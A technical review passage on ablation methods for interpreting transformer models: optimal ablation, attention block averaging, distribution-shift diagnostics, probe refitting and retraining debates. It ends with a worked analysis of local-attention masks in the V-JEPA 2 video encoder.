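A head that outputs 9 for half of the clips and 11 for the other half has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. Zero ablation changes its output by an expected squared distance of 101, compared with 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling, although all three remove the same information. For a head that alternates between −1 and 1, the mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation are identical. Checking the mean $\mu$ before the experiment shows which case applies.

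### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the best performance a model could have achieved without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete all the information the component's output carries about the present input, so they can differ only in how much they spoof.

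Optimal ablation uses the constant that brings the ablated model as close as possible to the intact one:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\; M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures the difference. The expected loss for a given value is $g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X[\mathcal{L}(M(X), M_A(X,a))]$, and $a^*$ is the value that minimizes it. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss. Any such replacement inserts a fixed or random value, so its expected loss is the average of $g(a)$ over the values it inserts, and an average can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. When the loss is a squared distance and everything after the component is linear, the component's mean value is optimal.

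Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of a small GPT-2 model as it completed sentences by choosing between two names. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The second column below shows the ratio of each method's loss to the optimal constant's loss for the median component.

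| Replacement | Loss relative to the optimal constant | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Random other input | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the damage under zero ablation came from the choice of zero rather than from the missing information. The ranking of components also changed, so rescaling the zero-ablation results would not correct them. These figures come from one task in a small text model, and the ratios in video models may be quite different.

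The replacement can also change where an effect appears to be. In a larger GPT-2 model, Li and Janson found that random noise made an effect look weaker and more spread out across layers than an optimal constant did. They corrupted the words that name the subject of a fact, restored the original attention output in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. With noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7%.

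There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers have to train it. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, uses batches of 20 examples for at most 1,000 steps, checks held-out data every 50 steps, and stops early if the loss hasn't improved for 150 steps. *MIB* minimises the loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the difference from the intact model's predictions. With a task loss, the constant can correct a bias of the intact model, and the ablated model may even do better than the original.

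A video encoder such as V-JEPA 2 outputs vectors instead of an answer, so the researcher has to choose the loss used to train the constant. Minimizing the squared distance between the intact and ablated final vectors gives a constant that preserves the representation as a whole. Minimizing the loss of a direction probe instead gives the constant that best preserves direction, which is a stricter test of a claim about direction. In either case, the constant should be trained and its effect measured on separate clips.

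The best constants also depend on which other heads are removed, so every new set of heads needs its own training run. Yang and colleagues tested 3,000 random sets of heads per model on each of two tasks. With mean ablation, they could compute each head's average once and reuse it, but optimal ablation would have needed thousands of training runs. Optimal ablation is therefore more suitable as a final check on a few important components. If a direction probe fails even with the most favourable constant, the choice of replacement is unlikely to be the cause. Li and Janson note that some spoofing may remain, because any value a component takes may carry information to later layers.

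Replacing attention with constants can also show by which layer information has arrived. Li and Janson replaced the attention output at the last word position with trained constants in every layer after a chosen one. The MLPs still worked, but the last position could receive no more information from other positions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the loss fell below 0.01 when the replacement began after about layer 35, so by then the last position had nearly everything it needed for the prediction. The same design would work for cutting attention from a chosen layer of a video encoder through to the end.

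### Averaging attention within a block

The replacements so far block a flow of information or overwrite a head's output. Rawal, Matyasko and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multimodality in VideoQA Transformer Models by Impairing Modality Fusion*, let information through but remove the model's ability to select it. Their method, QUAG (short for "quadrant average"), divides the attention matrix of a video question-answering model into four blocks: video tokens attending to video, video to text, text to video and text to text. Within a chosen block, it replaces each query's weights with their average. For a block with the set of keys $B$,

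$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n \in B} \alpha_{in} \quad \text{for } j \in B$$

The block's total weight stays the same, so the weights don't need renormalising, but the query now receives the plain average of the block's values. If the first two keys in the four-key example form a block, their weights become 0.4 and 0.4, and the output is 4 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 5.0.

Rawal and colleagues first tested QUAG on artificial data with two kinds of input, controlling how much information each carried about the other. The more a small transformer had to combine the two inputs, the more its error grew when the researchers averaged the attention between them. They then applied QUAG to every fusion layer (the layers that combine video and text) of two existing models, FrozenBiLM and JustAsk. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on two question sets, ActivityNet-QA and NeXT-QA.

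| Condition | FrozenBiLM, ActivityNet | FrozenBiLM, NeXT | JustAsk, ActivityNet | JustAsk, NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 43.6 | 55.8 | 38.7 | 53.8 |
| Question without video | 32.2 | 55.7 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| Attention between video and text averaged | 32.3 | 56.0 | 38.3 | 53.5 |
| All attention to video averaged | 43.1 | 55.8 | 38.2 | 53.4 |
| Attention within video and within text averaged | 2.4 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 53.6 |

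Rawal and colleagues conclude that the models reach high scores on many datasets without using joint representations of video and text. This is convincing for FrozenBiLM on NeXT-QA, because the model scores the same without video. The result supports a narrower claim for JustAsk. JustAsk loses more than ten points without the video, so it uses the video, but the average of the video tokens is enough. QUAG also leaves intact the processing that the separate video and text encoders do before the fusion layers.

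FrozenBiLM drops to 2.4%, far below its result with no video, because the language model can't process the question when averaging prevents it from attending to some words more than others. Averaging can therefore be a severe intervention where selection matters, even though it keeps the total attention weight the same.

The effect also depends on the questions. Rawal and colleagues built a test called CLAVI, with questions about the order of actions, that pairs each video with a version in which two actions are swapped. FrozenBiLM answered the order-dependent questions correctly for both versions in 54.1% of cases. This fell to 3.6% with a related replacement, which averages the video tokens before computing keys and values. The same replacement lowered scores on the ordinary benchmarks by less than one point.

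Block averaging is the better choice when the claim is about selection, for example that a token attends specifically to the ball's earlier position. In V-JEPA 2, each tubelet could serve as a block. Every token would still receive information from every time step, but the patch with the ball would get only 1/196 of the attention weight given to its time step. Yang and colleagues address a related question by replacing attention weights with fixed kernels, which keep a head's typical pattern but don't adapt it to the clip.

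## Telling lost information from distribution shift

An ablation can lower a direction probe's score in two ways. It may stop information about direction from reaching the vectors that the probe reads. It may also cause distribution shift, where the information still reaches those vectors, but the later layers or the probe perform worse because their inputs are unlike any in their training. Mean ablation and trained constants reduce distribution shift, but no replacement is certain to remove it, and the score alone doesn't show which effect caused the drop.

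Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the shift can be in image classification. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New ResNet-50s trained from scratch on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for that accuracy, and the original network lost about 63 of its 76 points because it had not been trained on such pictures. These proportions won't carry over to attention in a video encoder, but they show that accuracy can collapse almost completely while most of the useful information remains.

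### How the shift spreads through the network

Ablation changes the summed output of a layer's heads at one token from $a$ to $\tilde a$. The token's vector after attention then changes from $x + a$ to $x + \tilde a$, where $x$ is the vector before attention. This shift, $\delta = \tilde a - a$, can alter both the vector's length and its direction.

The shift can be especially disruptive if the cut includes an attention sink. In text models, some heads give most of their attention to a token with little content, often the first one, when they have nothing to transfer. If a knockout removes that token, renormalisation makes the head transfer content when it would normally transfer almost none. Researchers can check for sinks in a video model by looking for keys that receive a lot of attention from nearly every query.

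The normalisation step before the MLP rescales each vector to about the same length, which corrects a change in length but not a change in direction. Suppose $x$ has length 3 and the attention output $a$ has length 4, at right angles, so their sum has length 5. Scaled to length 1, the vector that enters the MLP has a component of 0.6 along $x$ and 0.8 along $a$. If the cut shrinks $a$ to length 1, the sum has length 3.2 and the components become 0.95 and 0.32. The MLP now receives more than one and a half times as much of $x$, even though the ablation did not change $x$. The residual stream keeps its shorter length, so whatever later layers add to it has a larger relative effect than usual.

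The MLP then applies thresholds that training fitted to other inputs. A small circuit from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, makes the consequences easy to calculate. It takes four numbers, passes them to three hidden units and answers "class A" if the sum of the units is above zero:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

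$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Each class has two natural inputs. The last two rows of the table are inputs that only an intervention would produce.

| Input $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
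| Average of the class A inputs: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First class B input, pushed towards A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

The circuit classifies the average of the two class A inputs as B, although no information about the class is missing. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 for both class A inputs and for their average, and 0 for class B, so a linear probe would classify the average correctly. The circuit fails because the average doesn't exceed any of the circuit's thresholds, and mean ablation inserts averages of this kind.

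The last row is the case that worries Grant and colleagues. They added the difference between the class averages to a class B input, and the circuit output A. An experimenter would take this as confirmation that the difference vector controls the class, but the result came through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Distribution shift can therefore also create apparent successes, and performance that survives an ablation may come from a pathway that the intact model never uses.

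In an extended version of the circuit, the same intervention looks harmless until a context input exceeds 0.75. The output then changes to a third class, which the untouched circuit never produces while that input is below 1. An ablation that seems harmless on one set of clips may therefore do damage on another.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the MLP matters here in V-JEPA, the video encoder that preceded V-JEPA 2. They ablated heads and measured how far the token vectors moved just after attention and again after the MLP of the same layer. The movement just after attention had almost no correlation with a head's importance rank (−0.05, where rank 1 is the most important head), and the movement after the MLP had a weak one (−0.21). The size of the change just after attention is therefore a poor guide to how much the ablation harms the model.

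Over several layers, the shift entering layer $l$, written $\delta_l$, grows roughly as

$$\delta_{l+1} \approx \delta_l + J_l\,\delta_l + \varepsilon_l$$

where $J_l$ describes how the layer's own update responds to a small change in its input, and $\varepsilon_l$ is the new change that the cut makes in that layer. Suppose a cut covers five layers and each contributes one unit of shift in the same direction. If the layers pass the shift on unchanged, it reaches 5 units. If each layer enlarges what it receives by 10%, it reaches 6.1, and if each shrinks it by 10%, it reaches 4.1. The later layers also compute their queries and keys from the shifted vectors, so heads that the researcher never touched may start attending to different tokens.

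### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe is also a trained component, so a shift can mislead it too. Direction probes such as those of Joseph and colleagues predict the cosine and sine of the angle of motion. Suppose an ablation leaves direction perfectly readable but rotates the way the vectors encode it, so that a frozen probe, trained on the intact model, reads every angle $\theta$ as $\theta + \varphi$. With directions spread evenly around the circle and $u(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, its score is

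$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(\theta+\varphi) - u(\theta)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(\theta)\rVert^2} = 2\cos\varphi - 1$$

A rotation of 60° gives an $R^2$ of 0, and one of 90° gives −1, even though all the information is still present. If resample ablation instead replaces the information about direction with that of a randomly chosen clip, the predicted and true directions are unrelated, the expected squared distance between them is 2, and $R^2$ is again −1. An $R^2$ of −1 can therefore occur whether the information about direction is intact or lost.

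Lost information and distribution shift can each make a frozen probe give confident, wrong predictions, which push its score below zero. A probe refitted to the ablated model can learn to predict the average, so lost information alone should bring its score to about zero. It can still score below zero on held-out clips if it overfits. Overfitting is a risk with the rolling-ball dataset's 392 clips, because five-fold cross-validation leaves about 314 for training, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in each averaged vector. Joseph and colleagues report their lowest scores only as "<0", so readers can't tell mild overfitting from gross misreading.

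A frozen probe can fail even because of changes in parts of the vector that contain no information about the variable. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features that all shared a source of noise. Only four of them depended on the label. A linear model fitted to such data can use the other twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. When Hooker and colleagues removed those twelve first, the fixed model's accuracy soon fell, presumably because it could no longer cancel the noise. A model refitted at each stage kept its accuracy until they began removing the informative features.

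Refitting avoids these failures, but a refitted probe may find information that the model can't use, because the model's later layers have fixed weights, as a frozen probe does. Joseph and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe for direction, removed from the vectors the features it used, and trained another. In the layers where direction first becomes available, they removed about 40 to 50 features before performance fell to chance. An ablation might destroy the features that the first probe used and leave dozens of others for a refitted probe to use.

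| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Direction is still available in much the same form |
| Falls | Holds | Direction is still available, but its format has changed |
| Falls | Falls | Direction is gone, or this kind of probe can't read its new form |
| Holds | Falls | The refitted probe had too few clips or poor training settings |

A more powerful refitted probe can decode information in more formats, but it may also compute the answer itself. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor network on the output of each encoder layer and tested how well it detected physically implausible events. The predictor did well even on the first layer, where simple probes do badly, and they think the predictor was probably doing the learning. A refitted probe in an ablation study should therefore be simple, preferably linear.

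Testing whether the model can still use direction requires a frozen readout that is part of the model. In a video-language model, this is the model's answer to the question. In V-JEPA 2, it could be the predictor that Meta trained with the encoder, since a clip should be harder to predict if the encoder no longer represents its motion in a usable form.

### Measuring how far the vectors moved

The cheapest diagnostic compares the ablated vectors with intact ones and needs no training. Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of vectors would have to travel to turn into the other:

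$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - \tilde h_j \rVert$$

Here $h_i$ are intact vectors, $\tilde h_j$ are altered ones, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that travels from $i$ to $j$. The distance means little without a baseline, because two samples of intact vectors also differ. Grant and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between intact samples. In language models, they tested three common interventions: adding the difference between two averages, reconstructing vectors with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features), and swapping learned parts of a vector between inputs. All three produced larger distances than the baseline. They didn't test attention ablation, but the same comparison would work for it, with a second sample of intact clips providing the baseline.

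They also measure vectors individually. For each altered vector, they find its nearest natural neighbours, fit the flat subspace that covers 95% of the variation among them, and measure the altered vector's distance from that subspace. In a video encoder, this could show whether a cut moves all tokens away from their natural values or only those near the ball. The best place to measure is after the normalisation step, because the next attention layer or MLP receives the normalised vectors.

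Good performance doesn't guarantee a small shift. In one experiment on artificial data, Grant and colleagues trained the swapping method either to produce the right answers or to keep the altered vectors close to natural ones. Both versions gave the right answer more than 99% of the time, but the distance from natural vectors was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Larger distances also went with lower accuracy when a method trained on one group of classes was tested on another. In a regression with 30 data points, distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The network was very small, so these results are a reason to measure the distance in a video encoder, but they don't establish how much distance is too much.

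When ablation causes a large drop, a small distance makes distribution shift a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because even a small shift can cross a threshold. A large distance leaves both distribution shift and lost information possible. A large shift $\delta$ can be harmless if the next weight matrix $W$ maps it to zero, since then $W(h + \delta) = Wh$ and the next step behaves exactly as before. Losing information also moves the vectors by itself, for example from a circle of directions to its centre.

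Grant and colleagues also prove that combining coordinates from different natural vectors can produce an unnatural one. If a network's natural vectors fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this. Resampling one head while leaving the others alone can create an unnatural combination of this kind.

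### Matched controls and graded cuts

A control ablation should match the main ablation in the number of connections cut, the attention weight they carry, and their arrangement. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed pixels from photographs of birds, either at random positions or as a single random rectangle, and trained new classifiers on the altered photographs. Neither pattern depended on a model's estimate of which pixels were important.

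| Pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels from an image loses little information because neighbouring pixels are similar, whereas removing a rectangle can delete a whole object, such as a bird. Neighbouring video tokens are also similar, so when an ablation cuts attention to every token near the query, cutting scattered connections is too weak a control. A better control cuts attention to a block of the same shape elsewhere in the clip. Matching the two blocks' attention weight is hard in heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, because no distant block receives as much attention.

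When the two cuts can't be matched on attention weight, a researcher can choose a control cut that moves the vectors entering the next layer about as far as the main cut does. If information about direction survives the control cut but not the main cut, the amount of shift can't explain the difference. The kind of shift still could, because one cut may push the vectors across a threshold that the other doesn't.

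Another safeguard is a control task, such as recognizing still images. If direction can no longer be decoded after a cut but performance on the control task is unchanged, the cut hasn't disrupted the encoder as a whole. But it may still have disrupted the parts that process motion without removing the information they hold.

Graded ablation makes the cut in small steps. Adding $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the scores of the chosen connections before the softmax multiplies their unnormalised weights by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model intact and $\lambda = 1$ is a full knockout. If the connections carry a share $m$ of a query's attention, every other weight grows by a factor of

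$$\frac{1}{1 - \lambda m}$$

For a query with 60% of its attention on the cut keys, the factor is 1.18 at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 2.5 at $\lambda = 1$, so a small cut keeps the vectors much closer to the intact ones. If the direction score already declines at $\lambda = 0.25$ and the matched control has no such effect, distribution shift is a less likely cause. If the score stays level until $\lambda = 0.9$ and then collapses, the vectors may have left the range that the later layers can handle. However, redundancy produces the same curve, because a probe can keep reading a weakened signal until it is almost gone.

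A researcher can also grade the extent of the cut. Joseph and colleagues did this with temporal thresholds from one to six time steps:

| Time steps removed | Direction, $R^2$ | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 33.7% |
| Up to 1 | 0.94 | 33.3% |
| Up to 2 | 0.85 | 33.0% |
| Up to 4 | 0.82 | 28.0% |
| Up to 6 | 0.80 | 25.6% |

Extending the cut from two steps to six lowers the direction score by only another 0.05, but it lowers accuracy on ImageNet, which has no motion to track, by 7.4 points. The wider cuts therefore mostly add general damage. The two-step cut is more informative because it lowers the direction score by 0.12 while barely changing ImageNet accuracy.

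### Keeping the cut and changing the replacement

Comparing several replacements for the same cut shows how much damage the worse ones add through spoofing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from a text. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, and removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words with each method. The methods were blocking attention to the words, substituting a special mask token, deleting the words, which shortened the text, setting their vectors to zero, and averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitutes.

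Blocking attention and using the mask token did the least damage. Setting the vectors to zero did up to 10.45 points more damage than the mask token, and averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The replacements caused all of this extra damage. The ranking is mildly encouraging for attention knockout, which also blocks attention, although Hase and colleagues blocked whole words in text models rather than chosen connections in video models.

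For an attention ablation, the same design means cutting one set of connections and comparing the performance drop under knockout, mean replacement and resample replacement. The smallest drop is an upper limit on how much the missing information alone explains, and the gap between the smallest and largest drops is damage added by the worse replacement. Optimal ablation extends this approach by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. The replacements must all delete the same information, which excludes zeroing the attention weights without renormalising.

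If every method gives a similar drop, the result doesn't depend on one particular replacement. But the methods could still share a fault, because they all combine an altered component with unaltered ones and may give the later layers combinations that never occurred in training.

### Adapting what comes after the cut

Refitting the probe rules out the possibility that the score fell only because the old probe couldn't read the new format. But the layers between the cut and the probe may still mishandle the shifted vectors and lose direction before the probe can find it. Refitting one probe directly after the cut and others at later layers can show whether this happened. If the first finds direction and the later ones don't, the information survived the cut but the later layers failed to preserve it.

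Retraining the later layers tests whether they could have preserved the information. The ablation stays in place, the layers up to it stay frozen, and the rest continue training on the original objective. Yang and colleagues retrained only the MLPs of V-JEPA after removing half of its attention heads, and performance partly recovered. For a fair comparison, the intact model needs the same extra training, which may raise the score even without an ablation.

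Recovery could also occur because the retrained layers compute the information another way. After an early cut in V-JEPA 2, later attention layers could learn to compute direction from the ball's positions, which the tokens still encode. Direction would then return even though the early connections had computed it in the original model. Extending the cut through all later layers, or keeping those layers' attention weights frozen, makes this harder but not impossible.

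### The dispute over retraining

Researchers have argued about this distinction since Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a test of methods that rank pixels by importance. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, trains five new networks from random starting weights, and measures how far accuracy falls. They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was removed or because the input was unfamiliar.

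Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one they used to rank the pixels. If accuracy drops after retraining, they think the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces another method for explaining image classifiers, argues that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about any particular model, because it scores a series of retrained models.

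Song and colleagues then showed that a ranking can do better on ROAR after losing information about the model. For example, suppose pictures have two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the first pixel. One ranking picks whichever pixel a given model relies on, so ROAR sometimes removes the first pixel and sometimes the second. Another ranking always picks the first pixel. This second ranking contains no information about the model, but it scores better on ROAR because a network retrained without the first pixel can only guess. On real images, Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps, which can't add information about the model, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring made the removed areas more compact, which makes them harder for a new network to fill in.

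Hase and colleagues object to the original argument. They say that, with a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in its confidence. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. Suppose a researcher trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then replaces a word with the mask token, which never occurred in that training. The model learned nothing about this input from the training data, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. An explanation based on that response would largely reflect those accidents, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned. The same worry applies to an ablated video encoder. Repeating the ablation on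 encoders trained from different random starts would show how much the result depends on such accidents, but training several encoders on a million hours of video each would take a lot of compute.

Their remedy is to make altered inputs familiar during the original training by adding to each batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words. The differences between replacement methods almost vanished, which supports the view that unfamiliarity had caused them.

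Ablation supports a claim about routing only if the score fell because the model lost information that the cut connections carried. The score could also fall because an MLP's thresholds didn't suit the new vectors. Either way, Hase and colleagues are right that the ablation caused the drop, but the confound that Hooker and colleagues described remains a problem for the claim about routing.

Retraining instead tests whether a network can obtain the information without the cut connections. If direction doesn't come back after ample retraining, the cut very probably removed it, but if it does, the original model may or may not have depended on those connections. Training a video encoder with random attention cuts from the start, following the approach of Hase and colleagues, would make the ablated vectors familiar, but it would also encourage the encoder to keep redundant routes. Ablating that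 encoder would then show how it passes direction between frames, which may be quite different from how V-JEPA 2 does.

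## Worked case: cutting attention to nearby tokens in V-JEPA 2

In V-JEPA 2, the direction of a rolling ball and the difference between physically possible and impossible events both become readable about a third of the way through the encoder. Joseph and colleagues tested whether the two abilities depend on the same attention by removing attention to nearby tokens in the layers where both appear. Both abilities got worse, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed under most of the masks. However, the published masking rule removes more than attention to neighbouring frames, which affects what the results mean.

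### Two abilities that appear at the same depth

To test judgements about physics, Joseph and colleagues used IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated clips. In an impossible clip, an object may vanish, change from a cube into a cone, or suddenly reverse its path. Each impossible clip has a possible partner that differs only at a single frame, the "breakpoint". In the early layers, linear probes were close to chance (50%) at telling possible from impossible clips. Their accuracy rose sharply about a third of the way through the network in the Large, Huge and Giant versions of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the depth where accuracy rises sharply the Physics Emergence Zone.

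The rise doesn't appear in every video encoder. The smaller VideoMAE-v2 models showed no reliable rise. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, probed the base version of the original VideoMAE on IntPhys and got 69.8% after the first of its 12 blocks, against 70.1% at the best layer. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, found on two other benchmarks that information about physics was weakest in the early layers and most accessible at intermediate to late depth. However, they probed at only four depths, a quarter of the network apart, which is too far apart to show a jump one-third of the way through.

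Direction may also be available before the zone. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports that a probe on the Large model distinguished eight directions with 96% accuracy by layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. Joseph and colleagues place the change in the same model between layers 7 and 8. The two results are compatible because the clips and measures differ. However, if direction is already in the residual stream, cutting attention in later layers will not remove it.

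Three explanations could account for the two abilities appearing together. The first is that many kinds of information become readable at that depth. Joseph and colleagues found that detecting shuffled frames showed a similar rise, but counting objects, classifying everyday actions and classifying ImageNet pictures did not, so the rise isn't general. The second is that the judgements about physics may be built on the representation of direction. To test this, they compared the features that the two probes used. These were nearly at right angles, at 69° or more in most layers, and overlapped no more than random sets of the same size would.

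That left the possibility that both abilities depend on the same attention heads. Joseph and colleagues measured how far each head reaches and found that, in the zone, some heads attend unusually close by in space and time, alongside others with a long reach. This was only another coincidence of depth, so they tested it by ablation. (Yang and colleagues, who removed whole heads from V-JEPA 2, also found that local heads matter: removing a quarter of all heads hurt action recognition more when they started with the spatially local heads than when they started with the individually most important ones.)

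### The clips, the masks and the scores

The direction task uses the 392 clips of a single rolling ball, filmed from 10 metres overhead. Each clip lasts 16 frames at 24 frames per second, or two-thirds of a second. There is no friction, so the ball moves in a straight line at a constant speed of between 1 and 7 metres per second. Because the path is straight, any two moments in the clip are enough to determine the direction, so a model that can't compare neighbouring frames could still compare distant ones. A second set of 280 clips, used to study acceleration, shows the ball accelerating from rest.

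Joseph and colleagues tested their distance masks at seven spatial thresholds ($s$, in patches), six temporal ones ($t$, in tubelets) and six combinations of the two. The table gives the main ones. The values in the column of token pairs removed were calculated from the published rule, not taken from the paper. The combined masks have two values because the rule can be read in two ways.

| Mask | Token pairs removed | Direction, $R^2$ | Direction from single patches, $R^2$ | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
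|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| $s=1$ | 2% | 0.96 | 0.65 | 71.4% | 33.8% |
| $s=3$ | 12% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| $s=7$ | 47% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| $s=13$ | 95% | 0.88 | <0 | 60.8% | 33.9% |
| $t=1$ | 34% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| $t=2$ | 53% | 0.85 | 0.48 | 60.6% | 33.0% |
| $t=3$ | 69% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| $t=6$ | 97% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 50.8% | 25.6% |
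| $s=3$, $t=1$ | 42% or 4% | 0.14 | <0 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| $s=7$, $t=3$ | 84% or 33% | <0 | <0 | 56.4% | 29.7% |
| $s=13$, $t=6$ | 99.8% or 92% | <0 | <0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

IntPhys accuracy falls to about chance at $t=3$, so attention within three tubelets seems essential for that benchmark. Cutting attention at $s=3$ or $t=1$ alone has little effect on direction performance, but combining the two cuts nearly eliminates it.

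Some of the smaller differences are within the noise. According to Alam, the labelled part of IntPhys that Joseph and colleagues used has 180 possible and 180 impossible clips. Consistent with this, every IntPhys score in their ablation results corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 360. With 360 clips, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a score of 78% and 2.6 for a score of 50%. The drop from 78.3% to 76.4% at $t=1$ is seven clips and may be chance, but the drop to 51.9% at $t=3$ is 95 clips, which is far too many for chance.

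The drop in accuracy doesn't simply follow the number of token pairs removed. The $s=5$ mask removes 30% of pairs and $t=1$ removes 34%, yet IntPhys accuracy is 63.9% under the first and 76.4% under the second. Even $s=1$, which removes only 2% of pairs (the query's own position and its immediate neighbours above, below and to either side), results in 25 fewer correct clips. This is the best evidence in the data that attention to nearby positions matters for IntPhys. It is not conclusive, because those 2% of pairs may carry much of the attention in local heads, and renormalisation would then greatly amplify the remaining weights.

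### What the temporal masks remove

As written, every temporal mask also removes all attention within a time step, although Joseph and colleagues label these runs "spatial preserved". With eight tubelets, the number of ordered pairs of tubelets that remain is

$$(7-t)(8-t)$$

out of 64. At $t=3$ this leaves 20, or 31%. A token in the first tubelet can then attend only to the last four, and one in the fourth tubelet only to the eighth. So the fall in IntPhys accuracy to chance could come from losing attention within each time step, from losing attention to nearby time steps, or from both.

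The result at $t=1$ helps separate these. If the mask works as written, it removes all attention within a time step and between adjacent steps, yet IntPhys accuracy drops by only seven clips and the direction score falls from 0.97 to 0.94. Most of the drop at $t=3$ would then come from also cutting attention between tubelets two and three steps apart. This would count against the claim that V-JEPA 2 builds direction in these layers through attention between adjacent tubelets, at least as measured by the pooled score.

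Joseph and colleagues label the unablated model $s=0$, $t=0$. But under the published rule, $t=0$ removes all attention within a time step, and $s=0$ removes attention to the same position at every time. The label may just mean "no mask". It would also make sense if the program removed only tokens whose distance is strictly less than the threshold, because no distance is less than zero.

With that strict rule, $t=1$ would remove only attention within a time step, and $t=2$ would be the first mask to cut attention between adjacent tubelets. The largest falls in IntPhys accuracy (from 76.4% to 60.6%) and in direction (from 0.94 to 0.85) both occur between those two thresholds, so they would support the claim about adjacent tubelets. The conclusion about neighbouring frames therefore depends on whether the program used "less than" or "less than or equal to".

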